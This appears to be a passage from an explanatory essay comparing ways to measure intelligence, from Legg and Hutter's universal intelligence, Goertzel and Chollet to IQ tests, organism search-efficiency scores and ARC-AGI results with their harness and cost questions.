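(0 + 1)/8 + (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/16 + (0 + 0.5)/32 = 0.297.

Fixed scores 0.281 and Far 0.266. No program can score higher than Near with these weights, so Near is the equivalent of AIXI for this small world instead of the full set of computable worlds.

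The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue fails at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that only records how much reward followed each action and usually repeats the action that did best.

The formula doesn't include resources. If a program called Planner lists all eight rows and works out the odds before every move, but opens the same boxes as Near, it gets the same score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that this would be true even if one of two such agents needed infinitely more computation. Legg and Hutter intended this. They called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", and argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person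 because its brain was smaller. They still wanted AI researchers to look for programs that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls intelligence. So part of the disagreement is about which quantity to call intelligence. The number of observations an agent needs does affect its score indirectly, because an agent that learns from fewer observations can start collecting reward sooner.

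An amputation needn't change an agent's score, because the agent is only the rule that connects observations to commands, and its arms belong to the environment. If Near loses the arm that reaches the right-hand box, it still sends the same command, but the box stays shut. The sum over environments already includes worlds where that box never opens. If the observer instead treats the arm as part of the agent, Near's score on the eight rows falls from 0.297 to 0.234 if it keeps trying to reach the box, or to 0.281 if it learns to open the middle box instead. The formula therefore avoids the amputation objection only if the observer has already decided where the agent ends.

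Giving every agent the same goal also makes low scores hard to interpret. A beaver may score badly because it doesn't care about the reward, or because it never works out what earns it. Legg and Hutter mention this difficulty in tests on animals, which have to discover the task as well as solve it. Yudkowsky wanted to judge agents by their own preferences, but an observer often has to guess what those are. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring an agent against every possible goal and taking the one it achieves best as its own. The commenter noted that this fails because every agent perfectly achieves the goal of obeying the laws of physics, so the method would assign that goal to all of them.

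### Disputes over the simplicity weights

The most serious criticism is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose another machine describes 010 and 101 in 3 bits each, and 000 and 111 in 5. Far then scores 0.313 and Near 0.25, so the ranking reverses although neither program has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could matter, but expected it to make little difference to how highly intelligent agents compare, as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unrestricted machine can badly distort the measure. A machine that makes AIXI expect low reward if it leaves an arbitrary routine can also bring the score of an agent that follows the routine as close to the maximum as one likes, and the score of an AIXI built for the original machine as close to the minimum. They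 concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Their machines are contrived, which makes them weaker evidence against the measure than natural machines would be. But a defender of the measure would have to specify which machines count as natural, and nobody has found an agreed way to do that. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that some restriction on the machine is necessary if the measure is to be unbiased. It also adapts the measure to machines with finitely many states and shows that a no-free-lunch result applies there. An earlier version, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008), treats that result as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

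*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. The general objection is fair, but 100 is probably too low. Each complicated environment has a negligible weight, but the number of environments grows nearly as fast as the weights shrink, so complicated environments together can still make up a noticeable share of the total.

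*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but argues that Occam's razor does not justify the weights. In the boxes example, the simplicity weights favour Near, which does well when coins lie together. If someone has deliberately put coins in alternate boxes, the formula gives too much weight to the simpler rows and a lower score to the program that would find more coins.

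Even with an agreed machine, no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore approximates the measure by running agents in environments generated by random programs. The 2007 paper had also suggested replacing K with a measure of complexity that depends on a program's running time as well as its length. An environment's running time would then affect how much it counts, but an agent's score would still not depend on how much computation the agent uses.

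### Dividing by the computation used

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel kept most of Legg and Hutter's framework but let the observer choose other weights. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he aimed to describe people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. His earlier paper, *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), suggested favouring the goals and environments that matter to creatures that have bodies and communicate with one another. In that version, having a body helps determine which tasks count.

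He proposed two measures. Pragmatic general intelligence is average success across weighted goals and environments. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also divides by the resources used. In simplified notation, it is

the sum of ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × η(Q) × V(π, μ, g) / Q over all environments μ, goals g and amounts Q.

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V(π, μ, g) is how well agent π achieves the goal there, on average, over a period that suits the goal. Q is an amount of resources, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) keeps both definitions and says that Q combines memory, time and energy for simplicity, which again requires an exchange rate between them.

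To apply this to the boxes, we keep the first set of weights and the single goal of finding coins. Suppose Fixed needs one operation per row, Near and Far need two because they check the first box before choosing the second, and Planner needs 16.

| Program | Universal intelligence | Operations per row | Efficient pragmatic general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.297 | 2 | 0.148 |
| Fixed | 0.281 | 1 | 0.281 |
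| Far | 0.266 | 2 | 0.133 |
| Planner | 0.297 | 16 | 0.019 |

Planner now scores much lower than Near, as Yudkowsky would want. But Fixed comes first even though it ignores what it finds. This is a common problem with dividing results by resources, because the second operation increases the reward a little but does not double it.

The same formula can raise an amputee's score. If Near can no longer reach the right-hand box, its best option is always to open the other two, as Fixed does. It finds slightly fewer coins, but it no longer needs to check the first box before moving on, and dropping that check raises its score from 0.148 to 0.281. If it keeps reaching for the right-hand box, its score falls to 0.117. Treating the arm as part of the environment would avoid both changes, as it does for Legg and Hutter. But Goertzel wanted to estimate his measure for real systems in the environments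 they live in, and some boxes are out of reach in a real amputee's environment. If an observer updated the weights to match, the amputation would affect the score again.

### What an agent knew already and what it had to learn

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its initial knowledge and later experience into new skills, without counting the time or energy it uses. A chess program with openings and tactics built in may play very well, but on Chollet's view this is skill, which is a product of intelligence, and the program's makers supplied much of that skill.

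To measure this, Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. During training, an intelligent system practises a task, gets feedback, and writes a "skill program" for doing it. The evaluation then tests the finished skill program in new situations, without the system's help. The observer sets the level of skill that counts as solving the task.

The next quantity is how far the evaluation goes beyond the practice. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and R the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | R) is the length of the shortest program that turns R into S. Generalisation difficulty is then

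GD = H(S | R) / H(S).

It is 0 if the simplest rule that worked in practice also works in the evaluation, and 1 if that rule is no help at all.

Suppose the task is to find 7 coins across the six rows where coins lie together, and the practice rows are 100, 110 and 111. Fixed performs perfectly on those, but finds only 6 coins across all six rows because it misses the coin in 001. If Near takes 20 bits to write and turning Fixed into Near takes 10, GD is 10/20 = 0.5.

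With these ingredients, a system's score on one task is

w × the sum of p(C) × GD / (P + E) over all sufficient courses of practice C.

Here w is the value the observer places on solving the task, and p(C) is the probability of a particular course of practice. P is the share of the solution's information that the system had from the start. E is the amount of new, relevant information the system encounters during practice, divided by the total information in the solution. A system's intelligence is its average score over the chosen tasks.

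Suppose two learners start with 10 of the 20 bits, as a built-in expectation that coins lie together, and w is 1. The quick learner picks up the other 10 bits the first time it sees them, so it scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The slow one has to see them three times, so E is 1.5 and its score is 0.25. A program that had Near's whole rule built in would have P = 1 and E = 0, and would also score 0.5. On a single task, then, the formula doesn't distinguish the quick learner from a program that didn't need to learn. The quick learner scores higher when the observer adds tasks for which the program has no built-in rule.

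*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates Chollet's measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure they required. It concludes that greater intelligence also means greater generality, but this is true only if the chosen tasks are varied, and Chollet leaves the choice to the observer. He says the values placed on tasks define a "subjective frame of reference", and that someone interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. The program lengths H also depend on a reference machine, which matters more for a 20-bit program than for a million-bit one.

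Losing an arm after training affects this score less than Goertzel's, because this score measures how people learn rather than how much they can do. A carpenter who loses an arm but learns a new language as fast as before keeps the same score for languages. She might no longer be able to reach the required skill at sawing, however long she practised, in which case her overall score falls only if the observer keeps sawing in the average. Similarly, a one-armed program in the box example can find at most 6 coins, so it can never solve the task. The observer could also make working with one arm a new task and measure how much practice the carpenter needs to get good at it, which seems a much better test of her intelligence than the work she can no longer do.

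The formula ignores how long the learning takes. A system that thought for a century about each example would get a top score if it needed only a few examples. Yudkowsky would count that century heavily against it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to that. Chollet wanted a definition that would help people build better tests, and says he isn't offering the one true definition.

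### Letting agents compete

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* proposed putting "a bunch of optimisers in a room" to see which one is left at the end, or whose goal is met. If one agent wants the room painted red, another wants it blue, and it reliably ends up red, the first has more optimisation power. The observer doesn't have to choose tasks or compare the agents' utilities. The commenter recognised that the method assumes an agent with a much higher rank will almost always beat one with a much lower rank.

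Another reader objected that contests can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, as can happen among predators. This can happen with the boxes too, if they can hold different numbers of coins. Suppose there are three rows of three boxes, with 3, 2 and 1 coins in the first row, 1, 3 and 2 in the second, and 2, 1 and 3 in the third. One program always opens the left-hand box, another the middle one and the third the right-hand one. Each pair plays on identical copies of the three rows, and whichever finds more coins wins the row. Left beats Middle, Middle beats Right and Right beats Left, each by two rows to one, although every program collects 6 coins in total.

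A rating system like the one used in chess gives each agent a single number based on its results against others. The three box-openers would all get the same rating, which implies that they are evenly matched, although in every pairing one is clearly more likely to win. Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by Hassan Masum and colleagues to rate AI systems this way over a wide range of tasks, but object that it doesn't specify the tasks or how much each should count. The reader who raised the problem of circles also thought that a single score would require a standard set of test environments. Somebody would then have to choose and weight them, which the contest was supposed to avoid.

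*Intelligence via ultrafilters* still compares agents in pairs but prevents circular rankings. It treats environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earns more reward there. It fixes in advance which groups of environments are decisive, rather than counting votes, and requires the overlap of any two decisive groups to be decisive too. If A beats B throughout one decisive group and B beats C throughout another, A beats C wherever the groups overlap, so C can't beat A overall. With finitely many environments, every rule of this kind lets a single environment decide everything. With infinitely many, mathematicians can prove that other rules exist but can't write one out. The method therefore clarifies what a consistent ranking would require, but doesn't give an observer a ranking to use.

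Comparing agents through contests also requires deciding how much a win is worth. Wolpert and Macready point out that one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many more, so that their averages are equal. Someone counting wins would choose the second method, while someone afraid of a bad defeat would choose the first.

A contest measures everything the agents bring to it, so it suits optimisation power better than intelligence. An amputee would probably lose more contests than before the amputation, as would anyone with less money or fewer allies. A contest also requires conflicting goals, so it couldn't compare a beaver with a chess program.

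### Whether optimisation power is one number

One of Yudkowsky's critics rejected the search for an overall score, arguing that there are different types of optimisation power. Natural selection produced birds and mitochondria, while engineers produced aeroplanes and batteries, and the critic saw no sense in which one set was simply better. Natural selection adjusts a vast number of details in parallel, so a wing works in ordinary air and in rare turbulence without anyone having solved the equations. Engineers can keep only a few variables in mind, and look for reasons why something works. But once they find a principle, they can apply it deliberately on a larger scale and move beyond designs that no small change would improve.

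Agents can still be compared on particular tasks. An aeroplane carries more passengers than any bird but is worse at landing on a branch. But there is no neutral way to combine the two results into one score, just as the table of boxes doesn't show whether Near's better result on 110 matters more than Far's on 101. The observer could report the full list of results instead of a total. The psychologist David Wechsler wanted intelligence tests to give both a profile of a person's abilities and an overall IQ.

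For people, the overall figure is more than an arbitrary sum, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a different choice of tests would produce a fairly similar ranking. Legg and Hutter warn that this needn't be true of machines, since a program could consist of separate tricks for each type of IQ question and be useless at anything else. No such correlation is known between the abilities of natural selection and those of engineers either, so their ranking depends on which abilities matter most to the person comparing them. Natural selection would rank first for someone who cared most about machines that repair themselves and reproduce, but engineers would for someone who needed a new design by next year.

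## What measurements on people, organisms and AI systems show

Ranking people by intelligence is much easier than ranking engineers against natural selection, because people have similar bodies and most want a good mark on the test. So an IQ test can give everyone the same time and equipment instead of dividing their results by what they used.

### How IQ tests treat resources and disability

Wechsler's test for adults, still widely used in revised form, includes arithmetic problems that people solve without pencil or paper. In another task, they copy patterns with coloured blocks and earn extra points for finishing the harder ones quickly. In a third, they have two minutes to copy as many symbols as they can. The examiner converts the total score to a scale on which people of the same age average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

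About one person in 44 scores 130 or more on an IQ test. That corresponds to 5.5 bits if the baseline is a randomly chosen person of the same age instead of random behaviour. But IQ only ranks people and has no zero point, so someone with an IQ of 130 isn't 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, and dividing an IQ by minutes would give a meaningless number.

An IQ examiner equalises only the resources outside the person. Someone who can hold eight digits in mind scores higher than someone who can hold five, and thinking quickly also raises the score, with no deduction for the extra memory or speed. Yudkowsky counts memory and processing power as resources, so an IQ test measures something between what he calls optimisation power and what he calls intelligence. It is closer to the proposal to adjust for an agent's external resources, such as money, but not for the capacity of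 its brain.

The way testers accommodate disability also shows what they want to measure. In 1929 Russell Leiter devised a test that an examiner can give by gesture, without either person speaking. The Columbia Mental Maturity Scale, from the 1950s, was made for children with cerebral palsy, who only have to indicate which of several drawings doesn't belong. If a child can't point, the examiner can point to each drawing in turn and wait for a nod or a blink. Newer Wechsler tests include a puzzle in which people choose the pieces that would make a shape instead of assembling them.

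In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested ten people with locked-in syndrome and a comparison group of healthy volunteers. Everyone had to answer with their eyes, so both groups had the same means of acting. People whose damage was confined to the brainstem generally did well, and the deficits the researchers found were associated with damage elsewhere in the brain.

Testers make these adaptations because they regard hands and voices as equipment for giving answers. If an IQ test were supposed to measure what people can bring about, the adaptations would be a mistake, because they would hide a real loss. This practice supports the amputation objection's premise that losing a limb doesn't in itself make anyone less intelligent. It also shows that the boundary between intelligence and equipment isn't the surface of the body. Examiners let people wear glasses and hearing aids but take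 away their notepaper, although glasses and notepaper are both outside the body.

Adapting a test makes its results harder to interpret. Answering by blinking takes longer than pointing, so the examiner has to relax the time limit and can't tell as easily who thinks fast. The published averages also come mostly from people who took the test in the usual way, so they are a less reliable comparison for someone who took an adapted version. Adapting a test works for people because small changes let them take the same test, but small changes would not let an amoeba take it.

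### Comparing an organism with blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare an organism with a random walk through the same possibilities. Their measure is

K = log10(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the average cost to the organism of reaching its goal and τ_blind is the average cost of getting there at random. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra unit means a tenfold saving, or about 3.3 bits. This is the earlier method of subtracting the logarithm of an agent's trials, with cost in place of trials. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) had already suggested building a universal measure by contrasting solutions with brute force. The cost can be in units of energy, but both of Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples count only time.

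The first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal. It has to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its length. Cells wandering at random spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so one would need roughly 100² / 40 to 100² / 30 minutes, or about four to five and a half hours. According to the paper, a real cell takes 100 seconds. That is 150 to 200 times faster, and K is about 2.2.

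The trip time of 100 seconds looks too short. According to the paper, the cell pushes out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each protrusion carried the cell forward by its full length, the trip would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5, which is still far better than chance.

K also depends on how far away the food is. Doubling the distance doubles the time a cell takes if it heads straight for the food, but quadruples the time a random walk takes, so K rises by 0.3 even though the cell follows the signal exactly as before. K is therefore not normalised for the difficulty of the task here, although Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it that way.

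The second example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, in water containing barium chloride. The barium destroys the heads of about 83% of worms within three days. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate it, which are complete by day 37. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known gene sequences differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones.

For the blind search, the paper assumes that the worm had to change exactly ten of those 2,700 genes, and that only one set of ten would work. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 possible sets. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10^27 seconds to try them all. The worm took 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, so K is about 21. (The paper also calls this saving "ten-billion-fold", but its own arithmetic gives a factor of 10^21.)

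Nobody measured the number ten. If we keep every other assumption and change only that one, the results are:

| Genes that have to change | Possible sets | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 21 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10^50 | 44 |

Under different assumptions, a worm that grows the same head in the same 37 days could score almost nothing or twice the published figure. The authors call their assumptions very conservative, and some are. They limit the blind searcher to the genes that responded, which narrows the search greatly, and they give it all the worm's stem cells. But they also assume that only one solution exists, which raises the score. If one set of genes in a million worked, K would fall by 6.

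A high K is also weak evidence that the method was clever. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares two ways of reaching a target sequence by random changes. With b possible letters and L positions to correct, guessing the whole sequence at once takes b^L rounds on average. Correcting the positions in order, and keeping each correct letter, takes L/p − (L − 1) rounds, where p is the chance of getting the next letter right in a given round. With four letters, ten positions and a p of 1%, the first method takes 1,048,576 rounds and the second takes 991, so K is 3. With twenty positions K is 8.7, even though the second method involves no foresight.

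Chis-Ciure and Levin expect the objection that organisms obviously beat blind search, and reply that K makes this truism something researchers can compute, compare and refute. They also accept that K depends on the choice of search space. For a small circuit of brain cells, they say, the random walk could go through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of pulses, and each choice would give a different score. They consider it a virtue that researchers must state such choices to use K.

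When two organisms face the same problem, the blind search cancels out of the comparison. A worm that took 74 days would score 0.3 less than one that took 37, however many genes we assumed. But this only compares two times, which doesn't require a blind search. When the problems differ, the assumptions can affect the scores more than the organisms do, so the figures of 2 and 21 don't show that a flatworm is more intelligent than an amoeba.

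### Scores, costs and moves on ARC-AGI

A test that both people and machines can take doesn't need an imaginary searcher. ARC-AGI is a series of such tests that Chollet began in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, publishes each system's score next to its cost per task. Its *Leaderboard* calls the relation between the two a key measure of efficiency.

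Early results show why cost matters. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in late 2024, at an estimated $200 per task. With more computation, it scored 88% at $20,000 per task. Between these two points on its production function, a hundredfold increase in cost raised the score by 12 percentage points.

For the second version, eWeek reported in 2025 that a panel of people averaged 60% at $17 per task, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200. People scored higher at lower cost, so the partial ordering ranks them above o1-pro without a formula for combining score and cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The entry scored lower than the panel but cost much less, so neither ranks above the other. Dividing score by cost would rate the entry 34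 times higher than the panel, even though the panel solved more than twice as many puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten finished.

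The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and lists data, time, computation and risk as resources. It then reduces them all to the number of moves the player submits to the game, without counting the reasoning between moves. Counting moves makes sense for data and risk, since each move reveals something and may lose the game. But like Tyler's count of trials, it leaves out computation.

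For each level a system completes, the score is

min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the median for people who completed that level on their first attempt. (The paper's printed equation applies the cap before squaring, but its text gives a maximum of 115%, and *VISTA* (2026) writes the official score in the form above.) If the median person needs 20 actions, a system that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

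To save money, ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human number of actions on a level, so no completed level can score less than 4%. The paper gives the example of a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person and scores 1%, but ARC Prize would stop that system before it finished the level.

The score depends on which person's result is used as h. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and the cap was 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored 0.37% and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In the April version of the paper, which used the new baseline, they scored 0.40% and 0.50%. This reversed their order, but both models' scores are so low that the order matters little.

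Even under the easier rule, a score of 100% is not average human performance, because each level's median excludes players who gave up on it. OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average tester scored 48%. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026) uses the same formula for a set of mazes and sets h at 70% of the permitted steps, which it describes as a practical threshold, not a human baseline.

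By September 2026 the scores were no longer tiny. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's newest model on 55 private games. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Cost per game | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost per game |
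|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

In the standard harness, the cheapest run got the best score, which doesn't fit the usual production function, where spending more brings a better result. A likely reason is that a model that understands a game finishes it in a few moves, while one that doesn't keeps making moves that lead nowhere, and each move costs money. Spending is therefore partly a result of how well the model plays, so an observer can't treat it simply as an input.

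At maximum effort in the second harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might solve games but need far more exploration than people. It found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. Counting actions therefore distinguished between the systems less than the designers had hoped. The capped score also can't distinguish between the best systems, because a system that takes half as many actions as a person would score 400% without the cap but gets 115% with it. For this reason, *VISTA* also reports total actions.

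### Whether the harness belongs to the model

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model can retain. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize says the other harness uses features designed by the model's provider. That harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

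OpenAI had argued in July that this kind of memory is part of the model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to a sixth. OpenAI says it trains and sells its models with this memory.

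The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view, that the 99.9% was achieved by an assembled system. Its best evidence is in the bottom row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's memory and reasoning effort set to none. Without that memory, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort.

That shows how much memory matters, but not that the software did the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, on public games that are easier than the private ones. Most of the difference between that score and Astra's must come from the models. The software contains no information about the games and only stores what the model has produced.

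Some harnesses are designed with knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers at Duke University built after studying a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The first result reflects the researchers' understanding as well as the model's. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as companies report the settings and the cost.

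It seems right to count the memory as part of the model when comparing it with people, because nobody erased the testers' thoughts after every move. The standard harness also gives a model all the information it needs to win, so the best possible result is the same with or without the memory. Taking the memory away therefore resembles taking Otto's notebook more than removing a hand. For comparing models with each other, the standard harness has the advantage that no company designed it for its own product. But a score from one harness shouldn't be compared with a score from the other. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

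Tools that the model makes for itself are harder to classify. In a third harness, Astra could run programs, and for one maze game it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols' movements. Writing them took intelligence, but the human testers had no computer or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### How the unit of cost changes the verdict

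Astra needs fewer moves than the median tester but costs more per game, and how much more depends on which of a person's costs one counts. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game before bonuses. It also calculated the energy a tester's brain uses, which at 20 watts and household electricity prices comes to 0.067 cents a game. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, which is 27 times the tester's fee and roughly 500,000 times the cost of the brain's energy.

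ARC Prize considers the brain's energy use the closer comparison with a machine. But the price of using Astra also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit, while the figure of 0.067 cents leaves out the tester's food, upbringing and schooling. It would be fairer to compare the tester's fee with Astra's price, or the brain's energy use with the computer's.

Whether AI appears to be getting more efficient also depends on which prices are compared. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running language models on standard tests. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Only the first trend measures efficiency, since the second compares models that perform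 at different levels.

Even the first figure mixes several causes. To isolate improvement in the programs themselves, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone may download and run, which limits the effect of companies' pricing, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. They found an improvement of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses a figure of 3.22 for a test of hard science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and compares it with raw price falls of 9 to 900 times a year on various tests. Part of the difference comes from extra training, because a company can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times more computation to train it. Counting only the cost of each answer leaves out that training and so overstates the gain in efficiency.

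Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. If one model costs $1 per million tokens and needs 10,000 for a task, while another costs 50 cents per million and needs 40,000, the second costs twice as much per task despite its lower token price. According to The Next Web, Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only 75% more per task at maximum effort, so it must use fewer tokens per task. The two models had equal scores on the general index that the article cites, which its makers have since replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, was therefore more cost-efficient on that index, but it was far behind on ARC-AGI-3.

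*The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026) estimates how the price per task changes over time. It multiplies each model's price by the number of tokens the model generates on a fixed set of tests, and adjusts for quality. From April 2025 the index rises by 0.31 a year, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. The difference from the comparison series is just as uncertain. The paper concludes that its data on tasks "cannot distinguish a rise from a fall".

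The token counts are the weak point. The researchers took them in August 2026 and applied them to earlier months, and they had prices per task for only 14 of the 87 models that had offered the lowest cost for their quality. The study is therefore not good evidence that AI is getting more expensive per task. It does show that a well-measured price per token can't substitute for a price per task when the number of tokens is poorly known.

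None of these attempts measures a whole production function. The two runs of o3 and the six effort settings for Astra come closest, but in both cases several resources vary together. The table shows which of the four methods for combining results and resources each attempt uses.

| Attempt | What it scores | Resources it counts | Where the agent ends | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test | Correct answers, ranked among people of the same age | None, because time and aids are equal | The mind, with hands, voice and glasses as equipment | Partial ordering, at equal resources |
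| K, from Chis-Ciure and Levin | Reaching food or growing a head | Time | The organism, whose body the blind searcher shares | Subtracting blind search, on a logarithmic scale |
| ARC-AGI score beside cost | Puzzles or levels solved | Dollars | The model and its harness | Partial ordering |
| ARC-AGI-3 level score | Levels completed | Actions | The model and its harness | Division, relative to people and then squared |
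| Price of a fixed test score, from Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching that score | Dollars, with and without hardware | The whole service, then the program alone | Production function, at one level of output |
| Price per task, from *The Price of Intelligence* | A fixed set of tests, adjusted for quality | Dollars | The whole service | Production function, read backwards from quality to cost |
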